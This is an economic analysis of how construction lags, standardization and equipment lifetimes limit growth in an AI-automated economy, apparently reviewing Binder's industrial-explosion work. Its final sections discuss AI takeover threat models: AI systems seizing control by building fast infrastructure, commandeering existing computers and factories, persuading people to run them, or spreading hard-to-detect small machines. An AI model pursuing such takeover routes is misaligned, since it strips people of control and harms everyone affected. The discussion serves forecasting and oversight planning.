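The simple formula would give a growth rate of 0.37 with a two-year lag on all capital. The full model gives 0.49 because it applies that lag only to structures, which are about half of the capital. If equipment also has a half-year lag, growth falls to 0.46.

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut the usual time to three to six months, for an effective lag of two to three months. Some steps can't go much faster, such as hardening concrete, curing furnace linings, and getting a new chip factory to produce enough working chips from each wafer.

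### How design changes the lag

Faster design can shorten a project's schedule without changing the effective lag much, because companies spend most of their money after the early design work. In the hypothetical 78-month project described earlier, companies spend most of the money during 36 months of construction, and testing and start-up take another six months, so the effective lag is about two years. If AI completes the early design stages 24 months sooner, the first plant opens sooner, but its steel and concrete still go unused for about two years on average. An expanding industry can also design its next plants while it builds the current ones, so design need not delay them.

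Design affects growth mainly through what crews have to build and how quickly they can build it. When the economy grows at 0.70 a year, each extra month of effective lag cancels out a 6% gain in yield, compared with only 0.4% at today's interest rates of about 5%. At that growth rate, a bespoke plant that yields 10% more than a standard one but has a lag two months longer would reduce growth.

This makes repetition more valuable. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that French levels of standardization would have cut 0.8 to 1.3 years from the construction of American reactors. That would have shortened the effective lag by five to eight months. In an economy growing at 0.70 a year, a plant would need a 32–58% higher yield to make up for that much extra lag.

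Fast growth also lowers the value of a good fit. In the earlier break-even example, poor fit cost a standard plant $79 million in present value at a discount rate of 8%. At 70%, the same annual loss would cost about $11 million, because losses in later years would have almost no present value. The owner would gain more from another standard plant than from waiting for one that fits better. Bespoke design could still be worthwhile if it made a plant cheaper or quicker to build, for example by avoiding months of work on difficult ground.

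Small units can start producing one at a time. Suppose builders spend a year installing 100 small units, each of which starts a month after they pay for it. The effective lag between payment and production is one month, compared with six months for a single large plant that takes the same year to build. At a growth rate of 0.70, buyers could pay 34% more per unit of capacity for the small units and still break even. Under the six-tenths rule, halving a plant's size raises the cost per unit of capacity by about as much, so this advantage alone doesn't justify very small units.

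A larger difference in speed can justify much smaller units. A unit with a half-year lag could be about one-eightieth the size of a reactor with a three-year lag and still support the same growth, even with the full penalty for its small size. Savings from mass production would make an even smaller unit worthwhile.

### Nuclear power, solar power and storage

Fossil fuels support the fastest growth in Binder's model, but oil would run short and burning the rest would damage the climate. Binder therefore also calculates growth for economies that run entirely on electricity from one source, using projected costs for 2030.

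| Source of electricity | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.68 |
| Wind | 0.65 |
| Nuclear | 0.50 |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 |

Solar power without storage can't run an economy on its own, so the more useful comparison is between nuclear and solar with storage, where nuclear is slightly ahead. Neither result accounts for everything a real grid needs, such as transmission and backup, and four hours of batteries can't cover a whole night.

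The nuclear figure also seems to omit most of the cost of construction delays. Binder compares these results with the zero-lag growth rate of 0.79, which accounts for delays only at ordinary interest rates. At a growth rate of 0.45, a three-year effective lag makes capital about 3.9 times as expensive, while a half-year lag makes it 1.25 times as expensive. Counting the full cost of delays would probably put solar with storage ahead of nuclear power, unless builders could complete reactors much faster than they do now.

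The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets nuclear power aside because reactors are large individual facilities that are slow to build. Binder instead redesigns solar panels to last one year rather than 25. Each panel is a thin plastic film that robots could unroll and pin to the ground with steel staples. Most of the material in today's panels protects them from decades of weather, so a one-year panel needs far less material.

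Current solar panels take about a year to produce as much energy as their manufacture consumed. Binder estimates that the redesigned system, including storage and a 1,000-kilometer transmission line, would take about ten days. When the factories, their construction and other production delays are included, the energy supply could double in about 16 days. This is a limit set by energy, not a forecast for the whole economy, and transport delays would lengthen it to several weeks.

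Nobody has built this system. It needs perovskite tandem solar cells, which manufacturers don't yet make at scale, and Binder allows for decades of engineering advances. Still, it shows that cheap design labor could matter most for growth when it is used to redesign a mass-produced unit for a different service life, rather than to fit each solar farm to its site.

### Plants that wear out early

The same reasoning applies to most other equipment. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine's later output hardly matters. The next table compares the values of machines that produce the same amount each year but last for different lengths of time, each as a share of a 30-year machine's value.

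| Service life | Value at a 5% interest rate | Value at a 70% interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 50% |
| 3 years | 18% | 88% |
| 10 years | 51% | Almost 100% |

At a 70% interest rate, a machine that lasts three years would be a better choice than a longer-lived one if it cost at least 12% less to build. At 5%, it would have to cost at least 82% less. At the higher rate, designers would use thinner steel, cheaper coatings and simpler foundations wherever they could do so safely. They might also choose a less efficient machine if a factory could make it sooner.

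In the third part of the series, Binder says a 10% cut in the capital needed per unit of output is probably conservative. Larger cuts are much more uncertain because they depend on how far engineers can reduce each component. Binder combines cheaper, short-lived equipment with other changes, such as removing offices and replacing some specialized machinery with robot labor. The central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

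Some older industrial methods would have an advantage if labor were almost free. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel. Even so, engineers would have to adapt many kinds of equipment to robots, cheap labor and short service lives. Cheap design labor could let them redesign pumps, furnaces, tanks and machine tools within a few months. Manufacturers could then build each new design many times, which would lead to a new set of standard designs rather than an economy of bespoke plants.

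An engineer commenting on the third part proposes making the machines smaller as well. The engineer roughly estimates that a machine shop one-fifth the size in every dimension could copy itself in about five weeks, because most of its processes would run about five times faster. The estimate also assumes round-the-clock work and short-lived equipment. The engineer acknowledges that some processes, such as heating in ovens, don't scale this way, and offers no experimental evidence.

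### Chips, machine tools and a slow start

A fast-growing economy needs many products, and one slow industry can hold back the rest. In Binder's version of the model with existing methods and no offices, making energy free raises growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools, steel and other equipment then limit growth. Redesigned solar panels alone therefore can't make the economy double in weeks.

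Chips may be a harder limit, because chip factories are complicated and take a long time to reach full production. Binder, commenting on the series as djbinder, replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's capital and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. But Binder had not studied the problem in detail, and acknowledged that growth would be much slower if AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing as expected.

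Under the lag formula, if a slow industry held 2% of the economy's capital with a three-year effective lag and the rest had no lag, growth would fall from 0.79 to about 0.69 a year. If the slow industry needed 10% of the capital, growth would fall to 0.55. Binder's reply is therefore reasonable for chips in an economy that has settled into fast growth, as long as their share of capital stays small. It is weaker for the first few years, when there may be too few chip factories to supply the robots.

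Today's economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods to start growing at its maximum rate. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. "AGI" here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Cheap design could shorten the period before growth reaches its maximum rate by helping engineers convert existing factories and simplify scarce machines, but making machine tools would still require other machine tools.

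### Adoption, regulation and the odds of fast growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed three arguments for very fast growth and nine against it. They define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even, but warn against being very confident in that estimate.

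One argument that AI could lead to faster economic growth is that it could increase the number of researchers as well as workers, so that technology improves ever faster. A second is that the economy could grow quickly just by building more AI workers, even without better technology. A third is that automating many jobs within a short time could cause a large jump in output, even if the jump were temporary.

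They also find that delays in investment reduce growth only slightly, but this depends on how long and how rigid the delays are. Their model spreads each delay out, so some investments start producing early. If r is 1 and the average delay is two years, the growth rate is 0.50, compared with 0.43 when every plant takes exactly two years. With a fixed five-year delay, the rate is 0.27, or about 30% a year, which barely meets their threshold for explosive growth. An economy of very slow plants could therefore miss that threshold, particularly if people consumed much of its output.

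Companies may also be slow to adopt AI. Binder replies that slow adoption would only postpone the expansion. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* said that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected obstacles had not appeared. However, adoption of chatbots and coding tools is weak evidence about factories, because most software users don't have to replace any machinery. Some tasks may also be impossible to automate at first. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers. This assumes that people from the other 19 tasks could learn the remaining one and would be willing to do it.

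Regulation could have a larger effect. Erdil and Besiroglu think it could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally require lasting cooperation between countries. Binder argues that the profits would be so large that some country would allow the robots. The history of nuclear power partly supports both views. Even without a global agreement, stricter rules helped make American reactors slow and expensive to build, while South Korea and China continued to build theirs more quickly.

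Approval would delay bespoke plants more than standardized ones, because each new design needs its own review. Binder's fastest scenarios assume no regulatory delay. If a regulator reviews a design before construction, little capital sits idle during the review. But if a finished plant stands idle for three months until inspectors approve it, then at a growth rate of 0.70 per year, the delay has the same effect as losing 16% of the plant's yield.

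A forum member who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That is a fair description of the input-output model, which calculates what an automated economy could do if its owners wanted it to grow. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu put AGI about three decades away. A late start would delay the expansion but wouldn't slow the construction of plants.

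### Copies of an untested design

Fast growth makes design faults more dangerous, because most copies of a new design are young. At a growth rate of 0.70, 75% of capacity is less than two years old and 97% less than five. If a standard machine has a fault that appears only after five years, its makers will have built almost the entire fleet before they discover it. A ten-year inspection like the one at Civaux 1 would come too late, because 99.9% of the capacity would be newer than the plant under inspection.

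Short service lives reduce this risk. If owners replace a machine after three years, a fault that takes five years to appear does no harm. Engineers can also test a product designed to last one year for its whole life before building most of the copies, though a year is a long delay in an economy that doubles every year. They might shorten the test with extra heat or stress, but such tests can miss faults that occur only in normal use.

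Builders could also limit the damage by using several designs at once. With a large plant, they may have to choose between waiting to see whether the first one works and starting many copies before they know. A cautious builder would wait, so testing could slow the growth in the number of large plants even if robots could construct them quickly.

### Build times and an AI takeover

Some argue that an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, would take a long time because the systems would first need their own factories, power stations and robots. Forethought expects a faster industrial explosion to make a takeover possible sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

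The table shows how the choice between standardized units and bespoke plants affects the time an automated economy needs to grow tenfold. The lags are illustrative, and r is 1 in every case.

| If cheap design leads mainly to | Effective lag | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Small units that builders install quickly | 3 months | 2.8 years |
| Large standardized plants | 18 months | 4.8 years |
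| Large bespoke plants | 3 years | 6.6 years |

If small units become the norm, build times would give people only a few years after automation is complete to notice a problem and respond. Standard products from a few designs would probably give the shortest delay, but small bespoke units could be nearly as quick if flexible factories made them and each version needed little testing. Large bespoke plants would give people almost four more years, which would be useful but is still a short time for governments to agree on new controls. The slow first phase would add a few years in every case.

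The table probably overstates how much the typical plant matters. AI systems preparing a takeover could choose the fastest technology that met their needs, even if it was wasteful, rather than copy the typical company. They could also ignore sites where only a bespoke plant would work. Cheap design might lead most companies to build custom refineries while also providing a quick, standard way to make robots and solar panels. Build times would slow such a plan only if at least one essential product remained slow to make. Advanced chips are a plausible example, but existing stocks could reduce the delay.

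A takeover might also need much less than a tenfold expansion. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Binder writes about competition between countries, but the same arithmetic would apply to an AI system that controlled part of the economy. If the system could gain a decisive advantage after two doublings, even three-year lags would delay this by only about four years at r = 1.

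The argument from build times also doesn't apply to takeovers that use existing infrastructure. AI systems might take over existing computers and factories, or persuade people to operate them, and the design of new plants would then have little effect on the timing. When new construction is necessary, large plants may at least be easier to detect, because a building site is hard to hide for several years. Small machines spread across many ordinary factories would be harder to count, so inspectors might have to track key parts such as chips and motors instead.
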